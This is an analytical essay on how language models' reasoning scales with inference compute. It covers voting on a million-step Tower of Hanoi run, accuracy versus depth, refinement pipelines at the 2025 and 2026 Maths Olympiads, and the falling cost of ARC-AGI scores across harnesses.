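The two sides measure different depths. A problem's execution depth is the number of dependent steps needed to carry out a method the solver already has. Its discovery depth is the number of dependent steps the solver has to find for itself. For 15 disks the execution depth is 32,767, but the discovery depth is perhaps one or two, since the whole solution follows from the idea of moving the smaller disks out of the way. The argument that compute explodes on hard problems is mainly about discovery,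 while the collapse at eight disks is mainly a failure of execution.

### A vote at every step

If the failure comes from execution errors, better error correction should remove it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on a puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and had it make one move per call.

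The prompt for each move contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. The prompts included no history from before the previous move.

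Several calls answered each step independently, and each answer counted as a vote. Voting on a step ended when one answer led every other by k votes.

To find the error rate of such a vote, suppose that a call gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. It contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) · (1 − p)^j. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j · (1 − p)^(j+k). The first is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, and this factor is the same for every such pair. The vote therefore goes wrong with probability

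1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For p = 0.99 and the full 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead k | Error rate per step | Chance of a flawless run | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

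Increasing the lead from one to four about quadruples the computation and raises the chance of success from almost zero to almost one. Repeating the whole puzzle until a run had no errors would take about 10^4577 attempts.

For a task of s steps, a lead of k gives a risk of failure of about s · ((1 − p)/p)^k. To keep this below some small δ, k must be about ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)). The required lead thus grows with the logarithm of s, and the total number of calls grows roughly as s ln s. At p = 0.99, raising the lead by one vote keeps the risk the same for a task 99 times as long. Even a much less accurate model, with p = 0.9, has a 98 per cent chance of finishing all 20 disks without an error if it uses a lead of eight, which takes about ten calls per step.

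The cost becomes exponential again if each call has to make more than one move. A vote counts only if all m moves in the answer are right, and Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost then grows as p^(−m). At p = 0.99, the cost with 1,000 moves per call would be roughly 20,000 times the cost with one. Cost depends on the distance between checks in the same way when the verifier is perfect, but here the only check is agreement between samples.

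In the actual run, short responses had an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough. The system also discarded responses longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long responses usually meant the model had become confused, and beyond about 700 tokens the error rate rose sharply to roughly 10 per cent. The run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The choice of model depended partly on price. In preliminary tests, o3-mini had the lowest error rate per step, but gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest proprietary model for the whole task because a few extra votes cost less than using a more expensive model.

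### Where voting stops working

The result refutes the idea that a small error rate at each step must make a long chain of reasoning require an impractical amount of compute. LeCun's formula (1 − e)^n still holds for a single uncorrected run, but a system that can compare answers after every step doesn't have to rely on one.

Independent errors are essential, and even here the errors were not quite independent. One step took 18 votes to decide. The model's prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the model read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was really disk 2, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. The correct answer eventually won, but it would have lost if the misreading had been more common than the correct reading.

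Even if only one step in a million is of this kind, about 65 per cent of 20-disk runs will contain at least one and fail, however large k is. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random steps, two runs of the model never erred on the same step, but a sample of that size would probably miss a problem that occurs once in a million steps. Discarding confused responses reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between votes to reduce these errors.

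Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. The supplied strategy allows exactly one correct move in each position, so the correct votes all match. A mathematician writing a proof may have twenty good ways to continue. Suppose a model writes each of them 4 per cent of the time and one particular mistake 10 per cent of the time. At least 80 per cent of its samples are right, but the mistake still gets the most votes. A system could group answers that mean the same thing, but that doesn't help when the good continuations are different lemmas. Choosing between those takes judgement about where each leads.

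Above all, the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps. They say openly that they wanted to separate execution from insight. Not testing whether models can find the strategy makes little difference in Tower of Hanoi, because models asked for one most often suggest this one anyway, but it makes a large difference on a problem for which nobody knows the strategy. There, a wrong idea may look right for many steps, and several samples may agree on it because they come from the same model.

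Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at the missing part by having gpt-4.1-mini divide up multiplication problems itself, with votes on how to split each problem and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved all its test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. This is progress, but schoolchildren learn how to break up a multiplication, and the method is surely in the model's training data. The case for exploding compute depends on whether a model can find an unfamiliar decomposition, and the experiment shows only that it can reliably select a familiar one.

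### Accuracy by depth

Two studies from 2026 measured how accuracy varied with depth on other tasks. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared answers with and without a written chain of thought. He estimated depth by counting equations for MATH problems and calculator steps for GSM8K problems. The results below are for Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest of his three models.

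| Estimated depth | MATH, no chain | MATH, with chain | GSM8K, no chain | GSM8K, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Without a chain, accuracy falls steeply as depth increases, as one would expect of a network with a fixed number of layers, but with a chain it hardly falls. The chains grow modestly, from an average of 558 tokens on MATH at depth one to 839 at the greatest depths. Because the chains had up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32 or 64 for direct answers, Kurtulush notes that the benefit may come from the extra computation in general. The deepest groups are also small, with 52 problems from MATH and 14 from GSM8K.

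He describes accuracy with a chain as roughly independent of depth. But it drops from 88.3 to 82.7 per cent over six or more extra steps, which is about what a 1 per cent error rate per step would produce. That rate is hard to notice over seven steps, but over 100 it would reduce accuracy to about a third of its initial level. These benchmarks have too few steps to show whether errors build up.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested greater depths in *The Deterministic Horizon*. In their main task, a model has to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours, and the depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. GPT-4o, now an old model, was right 78 per cent of the time at depth 10, 34 per cent at depth 30 and less than 10 per cent beyond depth 50.

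This is faster than exponential decay. With a constant error rate, 78 per cent at depth 10 would imply 47 per cent at depth 30 and 29 per cent at depth 50. Guo and colleagues fit an error rate that starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The chance of completing d steps without an error is about e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²). By this formula, a 60-step solution would need about 20 attempts, compared with between four and five at a constant rate.

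Some of the acceleration may come from the design of the task. Any ordering of eight items can be turned into any other in at most 28 neighbour swaps, so the deepest problems all use longer lists, which are harder to copy correctly at any depth. The task also requires little discovery and is mostly a test of bookkeeping, like Tower of Hanoi. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the solution one step closer.

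Across twelve models, accuracy fell to 50 per cent at depths between 19 and 31, and o3-mini did best. On problems deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42 per cent by reasoning in text and 76 to 94 per cent when they could call a program that searches for the solution. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning added about one percentage point, as did training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,000 ideal solutions.

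Guo and colleagues conclude that the architecture of these models imposes a ceiling, because attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, becomes more diffuse as the chain grows. Their evidence for this is weak. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about a tenth of the increase in errors that their model of error growth requires, and the training experiment used one small language model. The newest systems they tested were Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so the figures cover models only up to 2025. They may understate what some of those models can do, because the reasoning models ran at medium effort.

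Meyerson and colleagues, however, found that their error rate per step stayed about the same as they added disks. Each of their calls started afresh with only the current position. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the contrast suggests that the error rate rises when a model has to keep track of the state within one long text. A system that writes down the current state and starts a new call can avoid this, provided the written state includes everything the next call needs. In Tower of Hanoi that is just the position of the disks, but in an unfinished proof it includes which ideas have failed and why. If the summary leaves out one of those failures, the next call may repeat it.

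## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: refinement compared with resampling

The million-step Tower of Hanoi run succeeded with a strategy people supplied, but contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for school students, have to find their own. They have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. Every answer must be a complete proof, and the organisers reject proposed problems that resemble known ones, so a model gains little by guessing numbers or remembering old solutions.

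In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42. The IMO certified DeepMind's result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI did not enter the competition. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, solved the same number of problems with three commercially available models. They used refinement, in which a model revises an earlier solution in response to criticism. For comparison, they cite an evaluation by MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. That evaluation used resampling, with each model writing 32 independent solutions to a problem and choosing the most promising one for people to grade.

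| Model | Best of 32, share of points | Refinement, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

Huang and Yang give their own result as about 85.7 per cent, which is 36 of 42 points. Five complete solutions, however, are worth only 35 points, or 83.3 per cent.

### Drafting, checking and revising

The same model does all the work, without web search, code or other tools. It first drafts a solution, with instructions to put rigour above all and, if it cannot finish, to present only partial results that it can prove, such as a lemma or one case. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all at this stage. Huang and Yang consider this too few for a typical IMO problem, and the drafts they inspected were mostly poor. The next call therefore gives the model its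 own draft and a new budget for improving it.

Another call to the model, with a different prompt, acts as the verifier. It goes through the solution step by step and lists the faults without trying to repair them. If it finds a critical error, such as a false calculation, it skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof. If a step may be true but lacks a proper argument, the verifier reports a gap, assumes the step is true and checks the rest. An optional review removes wrongly reported faults from the list. The model then revises the solution, and the verifier checks the new version.

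The loop accepts a solution only after it passes five verifications, and rejects it if serious faults keep turning up. Repeated readings can catch a flaw that one reading misses by chance, but not one that the model misses every time. Huang and Yang found the verifier "quite reliable" but did not measure its error rate. They also ran the whole procedure several times from fresh drafts, so the method combines refinement with some resampling.

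### How fair the comparison was

Huang and Yang don't report total tokens, calls or cost, so readers can't tell which method used more computation. With the optional review, a run that needs r rounds of correction makes at least 7 + 3r calls: a draft, an improvement, three calls per round and five final checks. A run with eight rounds makes at least 31 calls, about as many as the 32 drafts in the baseline. But several runs may have failed before one succeeded, and the baseline also used some computation to choose among its drafts.

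The grading also differed. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) explain in *MathArena* that experts write a marking scheme for each problem and two judges independently grade anonymised solutions. Huang and Yang published their full proofs as evidence and describe no outside grading.

They argue that using GPT-5 in both methods isolates the loop's contribution, even though GPT-5 came out after the competition and may have seen the problems. This claim is too strong, because the loop also had different prompts, a stricter judge and an unknown amount of computation. A better test would apply the same five-pass verifier to independent drafts until both methods had used the same number of tokens. If the drafts then did nearly as well as the loop, better judging would explain most of the gain. The poor quality of the first drafts suggests that independent drafts would not do nearly as well,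 at least for Gemini.

Early runs with Gemini also included hints to use mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. All three models later solved both problems without hints, though Gemini needed more computation to do so. Huang and Yang conclude that the hints only made the search more efficient, but the dispute here is about efficiency. If a model picks the right approach in one run out of ten, naming that approach in the prompt saves nine-tenths of the runs.

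None of the models solved Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of tiles that cover a grid under certain conditions. Gemini correctly found that 4,048 tiles are enough, but its attempted proof that fewer are not enough falsely assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares.

The best independent replication comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang released their code. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and graded its answers at 94.5 per cent, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7 per cent and would have placed 92nd. This result removes the doubts about hints and grading, but it again compares a long procedure with one that uses much less compute.

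### Why revising can beat starting again

Revising a proof keeps the correct work that resampling throws away. When a criticism identifies a specific error, such as a faulty inequality, the model can fix that error instead of proving the whole theorem again. Revision can also combine failed attempts, for example if one draft proves an upper bound and another proves the matching lower bound.

Suppose a proof has ten parts and a fresh draft gets each part correct half the time. About one draft in a thousand is then entirely correct. Suppose also that each round of revision fixes a wrong part half the time and spoils a correct part 2 per cent of the time. After many rounds, fixes and damage balance when 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or about 96 per cent, of the parts are correct. All ten are then correct at once about 68 per cent of the time. If each round instead spoils 20 per cent of the correct parts,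 the chance that all ten are correct falls to 3.5 per cent.

With m parts, a repair rate a and a damage rate b, the long-run chance of a perfect proof is (a/(a + b))^m. This chance still falls exponentially with m, but very slowly if revisions rarely do damage. If they never do, the number of faulty parts halves every round in this example, so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of m. The amount of computation that refinement saves therefore depends on how often the critic is wrong.

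This calculation assumes that the plan of the proof is sound. When it isn't, as in Gemini's attempt at Problem 6, repairing details can't help. The solver needs a new idea, which is a good reason to run the loop from several different drafts.

### A theory of combining attempts

*Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods mathematically. It treats the model as an oracle that receives a set of earlier solutions, called the context, and produces a new one. Each solution is either right or wrong. If the context contains k solutions, the new one is right with probability f(k) when at least one of them is right, and with probability g(k) when none is.

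Suppose the k solutions are independent and each is right with probability x. The chance that all are wrong is (1 − x)^k, so the new solution is right with probability

f(k) − (1 − x)^k · (f(k) − g(k))

A system can generate several solutions in this way and then combine those too. Suppose a model is right 10 per cent of the time without help and 80 per cent of the time when it sees four solutions of which at least one is right. One round of combining raises its success rate from 10 to 34 per cent, the second to 67 and the third to 79. Completing all three rounds takes 85 calls. The system needs no separate verifier because the model's ability to use a right solution among wrong ones serves the same purpose.

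The success rate approaches a ceiling, the value of x that the formula leaves unchanged. Bateni and colleagues prove that no arrangement of the calls can exceed the highest such ceiling over all values of k. Solutions descended from the same earlier attempts tend to be wrong together, so fully independent solutions are the best case.

Larger contexts can also confuse a model. In one version of the theory, f(k) = q^(k−1), and a context of only wrong solutions never leads to a right one. Combining two solutions at a time then gives x = q(2x − x²), so the ceiling is 2 − 1/q, which is 89 per cent for q = 0.9 and 33 per cent for q = 0.6. When q is 0.5 or less, combining solutions does not help.

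This version may also explain why longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. Suppose a system always feeds the model its most recent k solutions. Eventually all k will be wrong, and if the model cannot recover from that, the system's success rate falls to zero as it keeps running. Even if the model can recover, using only recent attempts lowers accuracy. With the 10 and 80 per cent rates above and two solutions in the context, a system that uses the latest two levels off at 62.5 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when the two are independent. Bateni and colleagues also mention theoretical work in which an overlong chain accumulates errors, which fits the rising error rates that Guo, Wu and Yiu measured on long sequences of swaps.

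To test their assumptions, Bateni and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier solutions to two hard questions from AIME 2025. Accuracy fell as they added wrong solutions to a single right one. Even so, calls given five sampled solutions were about 40 percentage points more accurate on average than calls given none. The test covered only two questions, with 30 calls per setting, so individual results could easily be off by ten points or more.

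Bateni and colleagues' theory explains less about the Olympiad than their introduction suggests. They motivate it with the idea that a model can combine partly correct attempts, but their mathematics treats each solution as indivisible. Some call must produce a completely correct solution before combining can help, so a 100-step solution with a per-step success rate of 0.9 still takes about 38,000 attempts. They leave partial solutions, which should allow larger reductions in attempts, to future work.

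### One long chain and exponentially many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let Me Think!* that independent attempts can be extremely wasteful on one kind of problem about graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. The model receives a shuffled list of a graph's edges, a starting point and two possible destinations. Only one destination can be reached from the start, and the model has to say which.

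They first compare one long chain with a majority vote among many chains of constant length. A chain whose length grows polynomially with the number of points solves every such problem, because it can search outwards from the start. A vote among polynomially many short chains barely beats random guessing, because a short chain is equivalent to a circuit with a fixed number of layers, and counting votes adds only a few more. The proof assumes that such circuits cannot solve certain problems that need very little memory, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also shows only that the number of short chains must grow faster than any polynomial, which is weaker than the exponential gap in the paper's title.

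The exponential gap comes from a simplified model in which each step of a chain looks up the neighbours of one point already reached in a graph. The graph is a row of d junctions, each joined to the next by a short route of l edges and a long route of 2l edges. The solver cannot tell which route is short, so a random choice takes 1.5l steps on average. A chain with a budget of fewer than 1.5l steps per junction reaches the end only if it guesses right more than half the time. The chance of this falls exponentially with d, just as getting at least 60% heads becomes less likely with more coin tosses.

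For 500 junctions, the theorem guarantees that a chain 2.4 times as long as the shortest route succeeds more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A chain half as long has a probability of success at most 3 in 10 million higher than a coin toss. For a vote to be right two-thirds of the time, it would need about 500 billion of these shorter chains.

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this by training small language models on shortest routes, routes found by a search, or full records of a search, including its dead ends. With five levels of junctions, the model trained on full records always found a valid route. The one trained on search routes succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes almost never succeeded. This last model's success rate matched that of random guessing at every junction, which is 1 in 768 with five levels and would be 1 in 786,432 with ten. When the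 researchers drew many samples on a smaller graph, accuracy improved as expected from random guessing.

They also tested three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B. These models needed roughly a thousand tokens per chain before their answers were better than chance, and voting helped only after that point. Gemini's drafts at the Olympiad may have had a similar problem. If a proof doesn't fit into 32,768 tokens of reasoning, drawing more drafts of that length won't help, but a loop that carries the work from one call to the next avoids the limit.

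However, these graphs are unusually well suited to a long chain. The number of points grows only in proportion to d, so one chain can visit all of them. The possible lines of argument for a hard theorem multiply at every step, and no chain of practical length could explore them all. Longer chains also need more computation per token, because a standard model's total computation grows with the square of the length. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once chains were long enough, adding more of them was a better use of computation than lengthening them further.

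*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes mathematics more realistically. In its model, easy steps such as algebra connect ideas within a cluster, and hard steps such as applying the right theorem are rare links between clusters. A search that rewards the rare links provably needs fewer steps to reach a new cluster, but it requires a way to recognise which links to reward. The paper also proves a limit on models that use only local information.

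### The 2026 Olympiad

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced full marks at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, where only seven of 666 human contestants achieved them. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded the solutions and that nobody helped the system during the test. An investor, Deedy Das, also reported full marks for four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. But according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Claude graded those four.

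*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives a more detailed account of one official entry, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that searches for proofs and checks them with a model. Official graders gave it 30 points, one more than a gold medal required. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own verifier and a separate jury of models had both credited its proofs of those two problems. A refinement loop can't repair a fault that its verifier misses.

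Huang and Yang suggest having different models check each other's work. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a system that does something similar on research-level problems. When its main model gets stuck, it can consult a "council" that includes Claude and Gemini. The system got the best score on the test, six or seven problems out of ten, but at significant cost.

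Other systems check proofs formally. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that a workflow of solving, reviewing and verifying, built mainly on GPT-5.6, solved formal versions of all six 2026 problems. It also solved 251 of the 304 formal problems in Lean-Eval, compared with an official 112 for GPT-5.6. Because a proof checker could reject wrong answers, this is better evidence for refinement than a score from a model judge, although it again compares different amounts of work. *Magenta* (2026) adds a final check that the formal proof covers the whole informal solution, which guards against proving an easier statement by mistake.

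*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of the model from that of the method. It tested the same five models on the 2026 problems, both in their makers' own coding agents and in AutoFyn, a system that works in repeated rounds. A model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, scored 32.0 points with AutoFyn, up from 20.7, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both setups. The report does not isolate the cause of the gains, since the systems also differed in running time, tools and access to reference material. But the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, with or without AutoFyn, so on that problem only a better model made a difference.

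## o3 on ARC-AGI and the falling price of one score

Few of the Olympiad systems have a published cost, so we can't tell from them whether a given level of ability is getting cheaper. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, publishes the cost of many of its tests along with the scores.

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one extra grid. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to the extra grid. Language models receive the colours as digits. François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar tasks. Most are easy for people, but GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024.

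In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased preview of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for two budgets.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

With the larger budget, o3 used about 170 times as many tokens as with the smaller one and scored 11.8 percentage points higher, a gain of 1.6 points per doubling of tokens. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. With the smaller budget, o3 cost about $35 for each puzzle it solved, and each extra puzzle it solved with the larger budget cost about $38,000.

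The unsolved share fell from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. Two points can't establish a power law, but if the share kept falling along one drawn through them, halving it again would take about 210 times as many samples, at nearly $1 million per puzzle. The score might instead have levelled off, as it does under majority voting. Even with 1,024 samples, the system failed on about 9 per cent of a separate public set.

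### Was o3 searching?

Chollet suggested, while acknowledging that he was speculating, that o3 searches the space of possible chains of thought while a second model evaluates them, perhaps much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. He thinks of a language model as a store of small programs, and of a chain of thought as a new program, written in plain language, that combines them. Such a search would explain why one puzzle can take tens of millions of tokens, since it has to explore many dead ends.

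Nathan Lambert disagreed in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), arguing that the system probably took a majority vote among many independent chains, with no tree search. The token counts fit his explanation well. Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens at both budgets, so the larger budget produced more chains of about the same length. A thousand chains of that length account for the tens of millions of tokens.

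OpenAI's staff also described a simpler system than Chollet did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese called the o-series models "just" large language models and credited o3's improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* likewise attributes the gains to ten times more computation in training and in reasoning during use. But OpenAI never published how the preview worked or how it chose among its samples. ARC Prize still called any explanation of the mechanism speculative when it tested the released version in 2025.

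The two accounts are closer than they look, because a single chain can try an idea, reject it and go back. In either case, the system generated many candidates and chose among them without proof. Chollet pointed out that nobody can run a plain-language program to see whether it works, so a model has to judge it, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar puzzles. A program in an ordinary programming language can at least be run on the example pairs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that repeatedly improve a program for one puzzle as the main theme of the 2025 competition.

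### What the same score cost later

The price of a high ARC-AGI-1 score fell very quickly after that test.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 (estimate) |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
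| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The programmer Simon Willison quotes the ARC Prize announcement that gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

ARC Prize described the change from the o3 preview to GPT-5.2 Pro as a 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year. That figure depends heavily on the starting point, because the o3 preview's last 12 points had multiplied its cost by 170. Any model that reached the same score without mass sampling would look like an enormous advance. Measured from the six-sample result, the price of a score of about 75 per cent fell roughly 54-fold in eleven months.

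Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than the 1,024-sample run at about 1/8,800 of the price. Lower token prices can't explain most of this difference. ARC Prize priced the preview at $80 per million tokens. If Gemini had used as many tokens per puzzle as the preview, its tokens would have had to cost about one cent per million, and no developer sells a frontier model for close to that. At $8 per million, Gemini's $0.52 per puzzle would have bought 65,000 tokens, compared with the preview's 57 million. Most of the saving must therefore have come from using fewer tokens, in far fewer or much shorter attempts.

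A modest improvement in accuracy may be enough to cause such a change. *o3 oh my*, a round-up of reactions to the December result, quotes the researcher Mike Bober-Irizar, who found that language models do much worse on larger grids but people do not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80 per cent fewer of them. Most ARC puzzles contain between 512 and 2,048 cells, and he argued that o3 was the first model to handle that many reliably. On this view, part of what looked like costly reasoning was difficulty in carrying out steps reliably, as in Tower of Hanoi, where a small change in the error rate can decide whether a long run succeeds.

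### Price trends beyond ARC

General estimates also show prices falling steeply. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, estimated a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for frontier models, with better algorithms contributing about 3-fold. The 54-fold fall for a score of 75 per cent is close to Epoch's median. The 8,800-fold fall is far above the typical range of both estimates, largely because the starting price was so high.

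The MIT researchers also noted that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had depended on more expensive models. The best available score can get more expensive even as the price of a fixed score falls, because developers spend the savings on harder problems. ARC Prize's testing costs show this pattern. Testing the o3 preview with six samples cost about $2,700 for 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testing Claude Opus 4.8 on the 55 games of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 cost more than $10,000, and that the model scored only 1.5 per cent.

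### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles keep the same format, but their rules combine several parts. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 53 per cent on the old puzzles at medium effort but 2.9 per cent on the new ones, at $2.52 per puzzle.

By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The best entry in that year's open competition, which limited computation, scored 24 per cent on a separate private set at $0.20 a puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 77 per cent at $0.96. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to November 2026, lists 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 but gives no costs. So models came to score highly on the second benchmark too, and from o3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro the score rose 74 points while the price per puzzle dropped by more than half.

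Gemini 3.1 Pro spent less than twice as much per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, but its failure rate rose from 2 per cent to 23 per cent. The average cost per attempt includes these failures, so it is a poor measure of how much computation it would take to solve a hard puzzle. ARC Prize had seen a related pattern in o3, whose longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

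ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so trying every move lowers the score even if it eventually works. Ordinary people score well below the maximum. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

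Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5 per cent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same kind of conditions and 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that passes each game position to the model and returns its move.

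In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, using features OpenAI built for its own products. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the whole run for each setting.

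| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI's harness also cost less at every setting, and it used 49 per cent fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved.

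OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this can happen. OpenAI found that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, when run in the official harness, lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

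The harness contains no hints about the games, so a large part of the difference comes from not repeating work. Repeated work is also what makes resampling expensive. The saving did not require a better heuristic or cheaper chips.

Better models still account for much of the rise. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. A widely shared comparison of 7.8 with 99.9 per cent mixed the two harnesses, and so attributed the harness's contribution to the model. The comparison with March is also inexact, because ARC Prize later changed the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward.

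Astra also doesn't seem to play by brute force. In OpenAI's harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote compact notes about the objects and rules of each game, then planned from them. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote its own search programs, including one that solved mazes. Those games still involved search, but ordinary software did it for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to have a language model write out each branch.

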